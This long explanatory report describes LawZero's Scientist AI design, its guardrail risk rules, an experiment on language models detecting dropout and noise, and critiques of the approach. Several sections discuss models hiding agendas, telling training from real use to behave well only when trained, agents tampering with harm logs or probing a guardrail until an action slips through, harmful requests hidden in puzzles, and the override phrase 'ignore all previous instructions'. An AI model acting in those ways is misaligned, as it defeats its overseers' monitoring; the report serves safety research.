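
In the 2025 version, Scientist AI has two main parts. The world model generates explanations of the data as statements about what causes what. The inference machine takes a question and a possible answer and returns the probability that the answer is true.

Suppose a lawn is wet in the morning, and the only possible explanations are rain and the neighbour's sprinkler. If rain was twice as likely as the sprinkler beforehand, and either would have soaked the grass, the probability of rain is two in three. Then somebody notices that the pavement is dry, which happens only 5% of the time after rain but 95% of the time after the sprinkler. The probability of rain falls to about 10%.

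Scientist AI should do this for every kind of data. The calculation is Bayes' rule, which Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, apply to explanations like this:

P(τ | D) ∝ P(τ) × P(D | τ)

Here τ (tau) is an explanation and D is the data. P(τ) is the prior probability, or how likely the explanation was before anyone looked at the data. P(D | τ) is the likelihood, or how probable the data would be if the explanation were true. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Multiplying the prior by the likelihood for each explanation, then rescaling the results so that they add up to 1, gives each explanation's posterior probability, P(τ | D).

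The prior gives shorter explanations a higher probability. Each extra bit needed to write an explanation down halves its prior probability, so ten extra bits make it 1,024 times less likely. Bengio and colleagues (2025) expect this to lower the probability of explanations that contain a hidden agenda, because instructions for scheming make an explanation longer without improving its predictions of the data. They add that the threat of hidden agendas needs more research.

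The inference machine answers a question by averaging over the explanations:

P(y | x, D) = Σ P(τ | D) × P(y | x, τ, D)

The question is x, a possible answer is y, and P(y | x, τ, D) is the probability of that answer if explanation τ is true. The sign Σ means that the products for all the explanations are added up. For the wet lawn, x might be "Is there new water in the rain barrel?" and y might be "yes". If the barrel catches water on 90% of rainy nights and never from the sprinkler, the probability of "yes" is 60% (two-thirds of 90%) before anyone looks at the pavement and about 9% afterwards.

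The averaging matters for safety because ordinary training can produce a neural network that relies on one explanation when several fit the data equally well. If an action is safe under that explanation but deadly under another, the network may rate it safe with high confidence. Averaging across the explanations includes the deadly one in the calculation.

Separating the world model from the inference machine could also reduce the amount of data needed. The rules of Go fit on a page of code, but playing the game well takes a large neural network. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo became superhuman because it could practise on games generated from the rules, rather than relying on copying experts. Similarly, the world model could generate as many practice questions for the inference machine as the available compute allowed. More compute would then bring the answers closer to the correct probabilities.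 Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that today's models, by contrast, become more prone to deception as developers train them with more compute.

The comparison with Go is generous, though, because Go's rules are known exactly, while LawZero has to learn the rules of the world from data. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of approach has generally done less well when it has to learn its world model.

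### Sampling explanations with GFlowNets

There are far too many possible explanations for anyone to add up the products for all of them. Bengio and colleagues (2025) propose sampling explanations instead, using generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, which Bengio and several other researchers introduced in 2021. A GFlowNet is a neural network that builds an object piece by piece. Its developers train it so that the probability of producing each object is proportional to a score they choose. In Scientist AI, the object would be an explanation and the score would be its prior probability times its likelihood. The network can learn from the scores of individual explanations without anyone computing the total for all of them.

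Most training methods push a system towards the highest score. Suppose three explanations have posterior probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%. A system that maximizes the score would return the 90% explanation every time. In 1,000 tries, a well-trained GFlowNet would return it about 900 times, the 9% explanation about 90 times and the 1% explanation about 10 times. Averaging the predictions of the sampled explanations gives roughly the same answer as the full formula.

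But the sample has to be large enough. In 100 tries there is a 37% chance that the 1% explanation never turns up, and it might be the one that predicts a disaster. A GFlowNet can also miss a good explanation because it never came across it during training. Bengio and colleagues compare the task to looking for all the world's mountains blind, with only an altimeter. They suggest giving the system every existing scientific theory to start from, so that it at least doesn't miss what people have already thought of. When they wrote, researchers had tried these methods only on short explanations in particular fields, using networks much smaller than frontier models.

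### Separating facts from claims

All of this depends on the training data being true, but text from the internet often isn't. LawZero's solution, called contextualization, is to rewrite the data to separate facts from what people merely said.

An ordinary language model trained on a restaurant review that reads "Best pizza in Montréal" learns to produce similar sentences about the restaurant. LawZero would turn the review into a record of who posted those words, on which site and when, which would be true even if the pizza were bad.

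Scientist AI then has to infer whether the pizza is good. Good pizza would explain the review, but so would a friendship between the reviewer and the cook. If 50 glowing reviews appeared overnight from new accounts, the best explanation might be that the owner wrote them. Fornasiere and colleagues make the same point using the example of an internet full of claims that the Earth is flat. An ordinary model trained on that text would tend to repeat the claim, while a model trained on contextualized data would mainly learn more about the people who make it.

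Bengio and colleagues (2026) give strict rules for the rewriting. A record counts as a fact only if it is a direct measurement, the output of a computation, or a proven statement. By default, everything else is a "communication act", a record of who said something, where and when. Even published scientific theories are recorded as claims. For every claim in the data, training must also include "the claim is true" as one possible reason somebody made it. Without that rule, the system would train on very few plain factual statements about many subjects, and it might not learn to handle such statements.

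A user could then ask how likely it is that the pizza is good, rather than what someone would say about it. This addresses imitation, one of the two problems Bengio identifies in current models.

LawZero still has to work out how to do the rewriting. Bengio and colleagues list what the process must achieve but don't provide an algorithm. One of their examples suggests that separating facts from claims will take some judgement. They treat "The Earth orbits the Sun" as a verified fact, although almost everyone who knows it has only read it or heard it from somebody else.

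### Training without regard to consequences

Contextualization addresses goals that a model might copy from people. Training can also create new goals in the model, which LawZero wants to prevent with a rule called consequence invariance.

When a traffic app predicts a jam on a bridge, drivers take another route and the jam may never form. If the developers kept adjusting the app according to whether its live forecasts came true, versions that nudged drivers into fulfilling the forecasts would score better, and the developers would unintentionally train the app to steer traffic.

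Consequence invariance forbids this by requiring that training never reward an answer for its effects in the world. The developers would train the app on a fixed archive of past traffic, without using the results of its live forecasts. They could add those results to the archive as ordinary records for training a later version. Fornasiere and colleagues note that the rule excludes anything like standard reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a reward that depends on the result, and adjusts. Companies rely heavily on that method to train agents.

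The app would still have to account for the effect of its forecasts, or they would be wrong. LawZero's approach is to ask hypothetical questions during training, such as how likely a jam would be if the app announced an 80% chance of one. Suppose that for any announced probability q, the actual probability of a jam is 0.8 − 0.6q. Announcing 80% would then deter enough drivers to lower the actual probability to 32%. The only correct forecast would be 50%, because 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5.

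A forecast can sometimes influence what it predicts, so more than one forecast could turn out to be right. If a trusted system put the chance of a bank run at 5%, customers might stay calm, but if it put the chance at 90%, they might rush to withdraw their money. A system with a hidden goal could choose whichever forecast served that goal. Bengio and colleagues (2026) leave the choice to ordinary program code, with explicit rules that people can inspect. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a rule that picks the forecast that commits least about the future.

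LawZero took part of this from earlier research on "oracles", AI systems that can only answer questions. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017) explores ways to use an oracle safely even if its goal is to escape and it could use its answers to persuade people to let it out. LawZero is more ambitious because it wants to train a system that never acquires such a goal.

Bengio and colleagues also define consequence invariance mathematically, in a way that mirrors their definition of goal-directedness. If two futures are equally likely given everything about the past, such as a coin landing heads or tails, then swapping them throughout the calculation must leave training exactly as it was. Training that favoured models whose answers led to heads would fail this test. The rule gives no protection when the futures aren't interchangeable, and they haven't analysed how much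 difference that makes. They also admit that the property is hard to check by looking only at a system's answers.

A model could still pick up a goal by accident. Fornasiere and colleagues think this is unlikely because training starts from random settings, which are very unlikely to contain a coherent goal, and moves towards a target that has no goal. The 2026 safety paper tries to put a mathematical limit on the chance of something going wrong between those two points.

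### A generator and an estimator

A system that only returns probabilities can't produce ideas, so Fornasiere and colleagues pair an estimator with a generator. If a car won't start, the generator might output a flat battery, an empty tank and a stolen engine as possible causes. The estimator would assign each cause a probability, given that the headlights are dim and the engine was there yesterday.

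The generator can also produce an argument in several steps: somebody left the lights on overnight, this drained the battery, and the flat battery is why the car won't start. If the estimator gives the first step a probability of 0.9, the next 0.8 if the first is true, and the last 0.95 if both are true, the whole argument has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95, or about 68%. The steps are in ordinary language, so a person can read them and ask for more detail about any that look doubtful.

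With this arrangement, LawZero has to make only the estimator neutral. The generator can be biased or even misleading, because its suggestions have no effect until the estimator has assessed them. Computer scientists have long known that a simple, reliable checker can make good use of advice from a powerful but untrusted source, much as you can quickly check a finished sudoku even if you couldn't have solved it.

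The estimator offers less protection against what the generator leaves out. If the generator never produces the hypothesis that the fuel gauge is broken, the estimator may keep assigning a low probability to the tank being empty because the gauge reads full. The generator's quality therefore still matters, even if LawZero doesn't have to trust it.

The parts have changed names since 2025, and to some extent they have changed jobs:

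| Job | Bengio and colleagues (2025) | Fornasiere and colleagues (2026) | Bengio and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose explanations | World model | Generator | Explainer |
| Assign probabilities | Inference machine | Estimator | Predictor |
| Control what gets out | Guardrail | Another copy of Scientist AI | Scaffold and Guardrail |

In the 2025 version, the world model came first and supplied training data for the inference machine. In the newer versions, the estimator learns directly from the contextualized data, and much of the world model is implicit in the estimator until the generator makes parts of it explicit. GFlowNets have also become less central. Fornasiere and colleagues don't mention them, and Bengio and colleagues (2026) set conditions that training must meet but don't require a particular method.

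### How the guardrail decides

When an agent proposed an action, the generator would list plausible interpretations of the safety rules, since an instruction such as "do no harm" can mean several things. The estimator would estimate the probability that the action violates at least one of these interpretations. If that probability exceeded a set limit, the guardrail would block the action, and a simpler system or a person could take over. Bengio and colleagues (2025) add that the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent, because otherwise the agent would find ways around it. A guardrail for frontier models would therefore need a lot of compute.

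Suppose an agent working on a hospital's computers proposes to delete a folder of old files, and the hospital accepts a risk of harm of up to 1%. Scientist AI finds three explanations of what the folder is:

| What the folder contains | Posterior probability | Chance of harm if deleted | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unused duplicates | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| Files that staff sometimes need | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.0018 |
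| The only copy of some patient records | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.0060 |
| **Average chance of harm** | | | **0.0087** |

The average is 0.87%, so a guardrail that relies on it would let the agent delete the folder. But if the folder contains the only copy of the patient records, the chance of harm is 60%.

Bengio and colleagues (2024) looked for a limit that would hold for the true explanation, whichever one that was. They imagined a committee of wise people, one of whom has the right theory, though nobody knows who. A majority vote can go wrong if that person is outnumbered. Following the most worried member is safe, but some members' theories are much less plausible than others, so the researchers worked out two rules that take plausibility into account.

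One rule picks the explanation with the largest product in the right-hand column of the table and uses the chance of harm under that explanation as the risk estimate. Here it picks the patient-records explanation, so the estimated risk is 60% and the guardrail blocks the deletion.

With enough data, the true explanation will have the highest posterior probability. If another explanation has a larger product of posterior probability and predicted chance of harm, it must predict a higher chance of harm than the true one, so using it overstates the risk. This proof assumes that the true explanation is among those the system considers, and it doesn't establish how much data is enough. It also assumes that the examples are independent and come from a source that doesn't change, which is unrealistic for an agent that changes its surroundings.

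For that more realistic case, Bengio and colleagues have a rule that ranks the explanations from most to least probable, using their posterior probabilities, and makes a shortlist. An explanation stays on the shortlist if its probability is at least a fraction α (alpha) of the combined probability of itself and every explanation ranked above it. The guardrail then uses the highest chance of harm under any explanation on the shortlist.

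Whether the agent can delete the hospital's folder depends on α. At 0.01 or below, all the explanations are on the shortlist and the estimated risk is 60%. At 0.05, the explanation that the folder holds patient records drops out, but the one that it holds files staff sometimes need remains. The estimate is then 2%, and the guardrail still blocks the deletion. Above about 0.091, only the explanation that the folder holds duplicates remains, the estimate falls to 0.1% and the agent can go ahead. That is lower than the plain average, so the shortlist rule is cautious only if α is small.

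The guarantee requires a very small α. For 95% confidence that the rule never underestimates the true risk, α has to be less than 5% of the true explanation's prior probability. If that prior is one in 1,000, α must be below 0.00005, so an explanation nearly 20,000 times less likely than the leading one could still block an action. Complicated explanations would have much lower priors than that, since every extra bit halves the prior.

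### What the caution costs

The cautious rules also block many harmless actions. If an agent made 1,000 proposals like the one about the folder and carried them all out, about nine would cause harm. The rules would prevent those nine by blocking all 1,000, including about 991 harmless ones. That makes sense if patients' lives depend on the files, but it is far too strict if the worst outcome is that somebody has to retype the canteen menu.

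The problem grows as the system considers more explanations, because almost any action looks dangerous under some theory. Bengio and colleagues (2024) list this as an open problem and warn that some simple theories might classify harmless actions as harmful no matter how much data the system collects. They suggest that the system could learn safe behaviour from a human mentor's demonstrations.

They also measured how much reward the rules give up, using a simulated ten-lever slot machine that explodes if a payout is too high. With α close to 0, the shortlist rule blocked almost everything, so explosions were rare but reward was low. With α close to 1, it blocked very little, and the machine often exploded. At values in between, it performed much like plain averaging, sometimes better and sometimes worse. Averaging prevented all explosions when the limit was strict enough. Bengio's post *Bounding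 the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* calls these experiments "toy settings", chosen because a computer can do the calculations exactly. The results suggest that a strict limit on the average may be enough for many everyday actions, and that the rules that give up more reward make most sense where a single mistake would be a disaster.

The shortlist rule could also help against an agent that hides the harm it does. If the hospital's system learns about harm from an incident log, two theories fit the data equally well: that the log shows when harm has happened, and that it only shows when somebody has recorded harm. The theories first differ when an agent tampers with the log. With a small enough α, both stay on the shortlist until then, so the guardrail could block even the first attempt, as long as tampering itself counts as harm.

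LawZero hasn't committed to either cautious rule. In the newest version, Bengio and colleagues (2026) compare the odds of harm if the system releases an answer or allows an action with the odds if it holds back. The guardrail blocks anything that raises the odds too much. If leaving the hospital's folder alone carried a 0.01% chance of harm, deleting it would multiply the odds by about 88. The guardrail might well block the deletion, even though its average risk is below 1%. The test still averages probabilities over all the explanations, although Bengio and colleagues recommend a safety margin for errors in the estimates.

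### From guardrail to safe advanced AI

In his launch post, Bengio listed the uses of Scientist AI in order: a guardrail, a tool for scientific research, and a foundation for designing safe AI agents.

For the first guardrail, Bengio and colleagues (2025) planned to adapt an existing large language model to generate short explanations of what could go wrong. This version would inherit the model's tendency to imitate people, which the complete Scientist AI is meant to avoid. LawZero would train the complete version from scratch. Bengio and colleagues wanted to work on both at the same time so that they would have something to offer if dangerous agents arrived sooner than expected.

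Scientist AI would help people decide which experiments to run. Suppose two theories explain equally well why a drug lowers blood pressure. An experiment for which both predict the same result would not show which is right. Scientist AI could simulate many possible experiments under each theory and pick the experiments that would reduce the uncertainty most. A guardrail would remove the dangerous ones, and people would carry out the rest. Scientist AI would not try to settle the question itself. Until somebody supplied new data, it would average the two theories' predictions.

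In the final stage, the most ambitious and least defined, researchers would use Scientist AI to find out whether and how they could build a safe superintelligent agent, meaning one more capable than people. Bengio and colleagues don't want to rely on an ordinary agent for this, because it might put a back door in the code it proposed. They leave open the possibility that no safe design exists. If one does, researchers might start by turning Scientist AI itself into an agent with guardrails, which would give it the agency that LawZero is now working to keep out. Bengio and colleagues think humanity might need such an agent to defend itself against a rogue system, since laws and treaties can make one less likely but can't rule it out.

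## Does the approach hold up?

Nobody can test Scientist AI as a whole, because it doesn't exist yet. The evidence consists of mathematical arguments, a small simulation and one set of experiments on other developers' models. In late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed three works: the founding paper from February 2025, the non-technical white paper and one experimental study. LawZero researchers also published a long theory paper with no experiments in the summer of 2026.

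### What LawZero has tested

In the experimental study, *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model can detect interference with its internal workings. They used dropout, which sets a random share of the numbers inside a neural network to zero, and Gaussian noise, which adds a small random amount to each number. Developers sometimes use dropout in training to make a network more robust, and people sometimes add Gaussian noise when they run a finished model. A model that recognised dropout might be able to work out that it was in training, and could then behave well only during training.

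The researchers tested eight openly available models, none of them frontier models, with 8 to 36 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). In each trial, they disturbed a model's processing of one sentence and then asked it a multiple-choice question about it. Each measurement used at least 1,000 trials.

| Question to the model | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these two sentences did we disturb? | Guessing, which gives 50% | All eight models reached about 80% or more, and most reached 100% |
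| Did we disturb this sentence? | Undisturbed sentences, for which no model said "yes" more than 12.6% of the time | At the highest strength, most models said "yes" at least 66% of the time for dropout and 95.9% for noise |
| Did we use dropout or noise? | Unrelated pairs of labels, such as "X" and "Y" | Only two models, both from the Qwen family, improved steadily as both disturbances grew stronger |
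| Dropout or noise, after up to nine pairs of examples? | The same examples with the labels swapped | Three models averaged above 75% with the correct labels |

The researchers also tested whether the disturbance simply made the models more likely to choose the disturbed sentence, whatever the question. They disturbed one of two sentences and asked an unrelated question, such as which sentence was about animals. When the disturbance was strong enough for the models to detect, they still answered at least 95% of these questions correctly, so it wasn't determining their choice.

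Telling dropout from noise was much harder. At the highest strength, the model Qwen3-32B correctly identified 99% of the sentences with dropout but only 14.5% of those with noise, most of which it also called "dropout". The average is about 57%, slightly better than guessing. When the researchers called the options "masking" and "jitter" instead, the model recognised noise up to 86.7% of the time.

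These are careful experiments, but they don't test any part of Scientist AI. They support LawZero's complaint about ordinary models, which can apparently detect more about how people are running them than one would expect, but they don't show that a model would act on this. None of the eight models had encountered either disturbance in training, according to their developers' technical reports, and Fornasiere and colleagues note that many recent models are trained without dropout. A model would probably recognise training by other signs, and the researchers cite a report by Anthropic that its recent models can already tell training from real use.

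The closest thing to a test of the guardrail is still the 2024 simulation with the exploding slot machine, which predates LawZero and is far simpler than any real agent. LawZero's research page lists no experiment on whether contextualization teaches a model to distinguish what is true from what people say, or on whether consequence invariance prevents a model from acquiring goals. It also lists no trial in which a LawZero guardrail is used on a frontier agent and compared with the monitors that companies already use.

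Bengio and colleagues (2026) acknowledge how much they have left to show. They use "theorem" and "proposition" only for results that follow strictly from their definitions, and they label the rest "claims" or "assumptions". Their statement that Scientist AI will be accurate is a claim. They also suggest an experiment that would cost much less than building the whole system, in which researchers would train an existing language model further with LawZero's method on contextualized data and see whether it became safer and reasoned better.

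### Could the predictor acquire goals anyway?

Developers choose what to reward in training, but not how a network learns to earn the reward. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger with a Brazilian footballer predicting his team's World Cup result. He can make sure he is right by forecasting a defeat and then playing badly. Consequence invariance, the ban on rewarding answers for their effects, is supposed to remove this incentive.

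Some readers doubt that this is enough. On LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk, one commenter replied to a post by Bengio and colleagues that a powerful system for generating hypotheses would probably generate some about itself, and that something equivalent to lasting goals could then arise wherever its picture of the world was wrong. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on the same forum, also predicts that the system would have the same kind of alignment failures as agents. The commenter is probably right that the system would model itself, but that doesn't give it goals, just as including the cost of the spreadsheet program in a budget spreadsheet doesn't give the spreadsheet goals.

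Bengio and colleagues (2025) discuss in the founding paper how agency might emerge. One of their main arguments is that a perfectly trained system could not serve a hidden goal, because each question has only one correct probability.

Real training is never perfect, though. Suppose a predictor answers a million questions with an average error of one percentage point. It might be off by about a point on every question, or it might be exactly right on about 989,000 and off by 90 points on the other 11,000. If those 11,000 were the questions about whether an agent was going to cause harm, the guardrail would be useless despite the low average error.

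LawZero's published safety case is a proof that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, provided such predictors are rare among equally accurate ones and training doesn't favour them. LawZero describes it as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

Nobody has verified those assumptions for a real system, and the one about rarity seems more doubtful. Bengio and colleagues (2026) describe a guardrail that would have to make 10,000 wrong judgements before a chatbot could seriously harm 100 users. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 1 in 10 to the power of 20,000. They say that this figure is only illustrative and that their proof doesn't need the errors to be independent. But a hidden goal is the kind of flaw that would make errors happen together. If one predictor in a million had a flaw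 that caused all 10,000 errors, the chance of all 10,000 would be at least one in a million.

Consequence invariance also excludes less than its name suggests. Bengio and colleagues work through a toy case in which a marker moves left or right along a line, partly in response to the system's predictions. Because left and right are mirror images, a system that obeys the rule can't keep steering the marker towards a point five steps to the right. It could still keep steering the marker back to the middle, which is its own mirror image.

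A network might also contain information about a danger without reporting it. Researchers call the problem of getting such information out "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK. To address it, LawZero relies on the system's step-by-step reasons, because training can penalize reasons that don't support the conclusion. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argued that such a system might withhold knowledge but wouldn't lie. Bengio and colleagues are more cautious in the 2026 theory paper, where they concede that the network could contain beliefs it can't put into words and that they have only partly solved the problem.

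So this objection still stands, though it is weaker against Scientist AI than against ordinary agents. LawZero's method would remove two known sources of unwanted goals, imitation of people and rewards for results, but LawZero hasn't shown that there are no others.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

Bengio and colleagues (2025) first proposed handling forecasts that affect events by asking the system what would happen in an imagined world where it didn't exist or had no influence. The system then couldn't gain anything by slanting its answer, but the answer would describe the imagined world instead of the real one. If a published election forecast persuaded some people to stay at home, a forecast that ignored the effect of its own publication would be off by the number of votes lost. The error would grow as more people relied on Scientist AI.

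The newer version avoids this error by looking for a forecast that stays correct once people have heard it, as in the traffic app example. But such a forecast doesn't always exist. Suppose the residents of a street lock their doors only if the announced chance of a burglary is 50% or more, and locking up cuts the real chance from 90% to 10%. Every forecast below 50% is then too low, and every forecast of 50% or more is too high. Bengio and colleagues (2026) would have the code around the predictor choose the forecast closest to the resulting real chance. Here that is 50%, which is still 40 percentage points too high.

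When several answers would each come true if given, the code may pick the one that makes harm least likely. That seems sensible, but whoever writes the rule is then choosing between possible futures. LawZero's reply to the objection is therefore good but incomplete. Forecasts would still influence events, though people could read the rule and argue about it. Bengio and colleagues haven't yet worked out whether their safety argument holds when several copies of Scientist AI make forecasts that affect one another.

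### Turning a predictor into an agent

An agent built by repeatedly asking Scientist AI what to do next wouldn't need many answers by a computer's standards. If it compared 50 possible actions at each of 100 steps, it would need 5,000.

LawZero doesn't dispute that this is possible. Bengio and colleagues (2026) exclude deliberate misuse from their safety argument, along with any agents that people build around the predictor. When the podcaster Rob Wiblin suggested that the approach might be more compatible with agency than people had realized, Bengio agreed and said he could have explained this better. He had focused on predictors without hidden goals, while other people were demanding and building agents.

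An agent of this kind would have one advantage over today's agents, because its goal would be in ordinary code that people could read, but that goal could still be bad. Almost any ambitious plan also goes better with more money, more computers and less interference from people. An honest predictor would therefore give high scores to plans that included getting these things, and a program that always chose the highest-scoring plan would carry them out.

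LawZero relies on the guardrail to prevent this. Its plain-language defence gives the example of a user asking whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The system estimates a 55% chance that the steps would work and a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause harm, so it refuses to answer. LawZero also expects familiar tricks for getting round a chatbot's rules to stop working. The system would treat "ignore all previous instructions" only as a record that somebody had written those words. LawZero adds that this needs more study.

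However, the guardrail is a separate layer around the predictor, so anyone who obtained a copy of the predictor could run it without the guardrail. Protecting people from this depends on controlling who has access to the predictor, as with other powerful AI systems.

### What approximation does to the guarantees

LawZero can only approximate the Bayesian calculation, and the accuracy arguments in Bengio and colleagues (2026) hold in the limit, as data and compute keep growing. For a real system, the researchers recommend safety margins and refusing to answer when uncertainty is large.

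Suppose a hospital wants to block any action with more than a 1% chance of harm, and the system's estimates can be off by 0.4 percentage points. The guardrail should then block every action it estimates has more than a 0.6% chance of harm. But setting that threshold requires knowing that the error is at most 0.4 points. In the slot-machine simulation, the researchers could calculate the exact probabilities and compare them with the system's estimates. They can't do this for real-world questions, where the system is needed because the exact probabilities can't be calculated.

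Experience can reveal some wrong risk estimates. If an agent performs 10,000 similar actions, each with an estimated one in 10,000 chance of causing an accident, the hospital should expect about one accident. If the real chance is ten times higher, there would be about ten, and somebody would notice. This check works for risks like deleting files, but not for a catastrophe that has never happened, which is what worries Bengio most.

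Even a perfect approximation would be limited by its data. If the records contain nothing about a new kind of cyberattack, the correct probability given those records may be low, and the attack may still happen. Bengio and colleagues treat this as a separate question that their theorems don't settle. They also assume that further data would keep revealing more about which explanation is correct.

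This is the strongest objection to the claim that Scientist AI would be safe by design, at least if that means its safety is mathematically guaranteed. An approximate version might still be a better monitor than anything companies have now, but LawZero would have to show that by testing it against real agents.

### Who decides what counts as harm?

Bengio and colleagues (2026) leave the definition of harm to the people who design the system. They admit that a definition strong enough to withstand a system searching for loopholes would arguably solve the alignment problem on its own. They argue that they can use an imperfect definition because it affects only the guardrail and their analysis of it. The predictor would not be trained to satisfy the definition, so training would not push it to find loopholes.

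This reply is good for the predictor by itself but much less convincing for a guardrail that watches somebody else's agent, because the agent does have goals. If the agent can keep proposing actions until one gets through, it will tend to find the gaps in the definition, whether or not it is trying to. If the guardrail wrongly allows one harmful action in 1,000, an agent that tries 1,000 unrelated harmful actions has a 63% chance of getting at least one past it. An operator could reduce the danger by stopping any agent after a few refusals, and LawZero's plan to consider several interpretations of each rule would also help.

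Small risks can also build up. Suppose the guardrail allows any action that raises the odds of a disaster by no more than 1%. If 500 actions each raise them by the full 1%, the odds grow about 145-fold, and a 0.01% chance becomes about 1.4%. Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest giving the system a total risk budget to spread over its decisions, but they leave the details to future work.

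They also assume that doing nothing is the safe choice. That is reasonable when deciding whether to release a recipe for a toxin, but wrong for an agent that controls a patient's ventilator, where blocking an action can be as deadly as allowing it. According to the paper, such cases need separate analysis. A hospital or power company would need that analysis before it could use the guardrail for anything urgent.

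### Which failures it shares with other methods

Scientist AI doesn't have to be perfect if other safeguards catch its mistakes. *AI Safety* (2026) takes this view, treating Scientist AI as one layer of protection that complements system-wide safeguards. But layers help only if they fail in different situations. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, illustrate this with ten safety methods that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together one time in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10% of the time if the methods always fail in the same situations.

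Dung and Mai, who work at universities in Bochum and Bonn, compared Scientist AI with six other methods:

- reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people prefer;
- reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which another AI rates the answers using written principles;
- weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model;
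- debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge;
- representation engineering, which changes the internal activity associated with traits such as dishonesty;
- iterated amplification, in which a person divides hard tasks among weaker AI systems and then trains them on the combined result.

They asked which of seven general problems could defeat each method.

| Problem | Does it threaten Scientist AI? | Other methods it threatens |
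|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost or loss of performance | Yes | Iterated amplification; unclear for debate |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | Unclear | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour | No | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
| AI systems collude | Unclear | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
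| Training on one narrow bad task makes a model misbehave generally | No | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Checking work is no easier than doing it | No | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations | No | All six |

Scientist AI has only one definite weakness here, fewer than any other method. RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization, the easiest methods to add to current models, have nearly all their weaknesses in common. If Dung and Mai are right, adding Scientist AI to those three would protect people much more than adding another similar method.

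The result is probably too favourable, though. Dung and Mai call their analysis highly exploratory, and they worked from LawZero's published design because there was no system to examine. They are also inconsistent about extreme capability, which they mark as unclear for Scientist AI in their table but call a failure mode in the text. Their reasons for calling it a failure mode are that agency might emerge in any sufficiently capable system and that even a chatbot without goals could manipulate people.

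Several of the favourable ratings also depend on the assumption that LawZero can keep agency out of Scientist AI. For example, Dung and Mai reason that Scientist AI won't fake good behaviour because faking requires agency. If LawZero failed to keep agency out, Scientist AI could become vulnerable to deception, collusion and bad behaviour in new situations all at once. LawZero's planned first guardrail would also do worse in the table, because it would start from an ordinary language model, whereas Dung and Mai's rating for narrow bad training assumes a system trained very differently.

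### Would anyone use it?

Of the problems they raise, Dung and Mai are most confident that systems built in LawZero's way will be substantially less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future. Developers would then have strong reasons to choose something else, even if Scientist AI were safe. Unlike an agent, a predictor also cannot finish a piece of work itself and can only help somebody else do it.

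Bengio and colleagues (2026) reply that the system can be useful even if the predictor doesn't act. Ordinary code around the predictor could search databases, run simulations and call other programs, then pass it the results as evidence. But consequence invariance rules out rewarding the predictor for what its answers achieve, so LawZero would give up one of its competitors' most effective tools.

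In the short term, LawZero wants to avoid this competition by selling companies a guardrail for their existing models. Bengio told Wiblin that a predictor without goals could improve the monitors companies already put around agents they don't trust. An employee also hopes companies such as Cohere will build LawZero's method into their own products, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*.

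The guardrail has a theoretical problem of its own. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves that a filter can't reliably block every harmful prompt to a more powerful model. Roughly, somebody could hide a harmful request inside a puzzle that the model has enough computing power to solve but the filter doesn't. LawZero could avoid this by making the guardrail as capable as the agent, which Bengio and colleagues already consider necessary. But the paper then raises the question of why anyone would use the untrusted system if the trusted one is just as capable and costs about as much to run.

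The proofs are about blocking every harmful prompt, so a guardrail that stopped most of them could still be worth having. A company that has already built its business around an agent may also prefer adding a guardrail to starting again, and the agent can carry out tasks that the predictor by design can't. The extra compute is a stronger objection, since a guardrail that used as much as the agent would roughly double the compute needed for every step.

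A LawZero staff member told The Logic that if everyone else's models became so safe that nobody bought LawZero's product, "we'll still be opening champagne bottles in this place". It would be much worse if other models stayed dangerous and companies rejected the guardrail because it was slow or blocked too much. LawZero hasn't published a false-alarm rate, and even a low rate could be disruptive. If an agent took 1,000 harmless steps a day and the guardrail wrongly blocked 1% of them, a person would have to step in ten times a day. A power grid operator might accept that, but most offices would probably turn the guardrail off.

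## What can C$300 million buy in researchers and computing?

LawZero has to build its guardrail and run it against capable agents to find out whether it works, which takes researchers and many chips. In February 2026 it said that "the vast majority" of its spending would go on compute, according to a Globe and Mail report quoted on Wikipedia. This is partly because Bengio says a safeguard must be "at least as smart" as the agent it monitors, a condition he stressed in Waters (2025), *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI*. Agents keep getting smarter, so the cost of matching them also rises.

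### The computing facility

LawZero's partners for the Canadian facility are Hypertec, a Montréal server maker, and 5C, which runs data centres. In LawZero's September release, Hypertec's chief executive said the two companies would build the infrastructure together, and the head of 5C said 5C would provide "dedicated compute capacity".

Neither said who would own the machines. Hypertec's chief executive called the project a partnership between "government, capital and Canadian industry", which suggests that private investors may pay for some of the hardware. If the two companies own the machines, LawZero will in effect be renting them. That would spare it a large upfront bill but leave it with no machines when the contract ended.

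Hypertec is also a partner of the telecoms company Bell, which is putting about C$5 billion into data centres in Saskatchewan, Mondaq reported. That experience should help LawZero, but LawZero may have to wait for chips and engineers because Hypertec has much bigger projects to work on.

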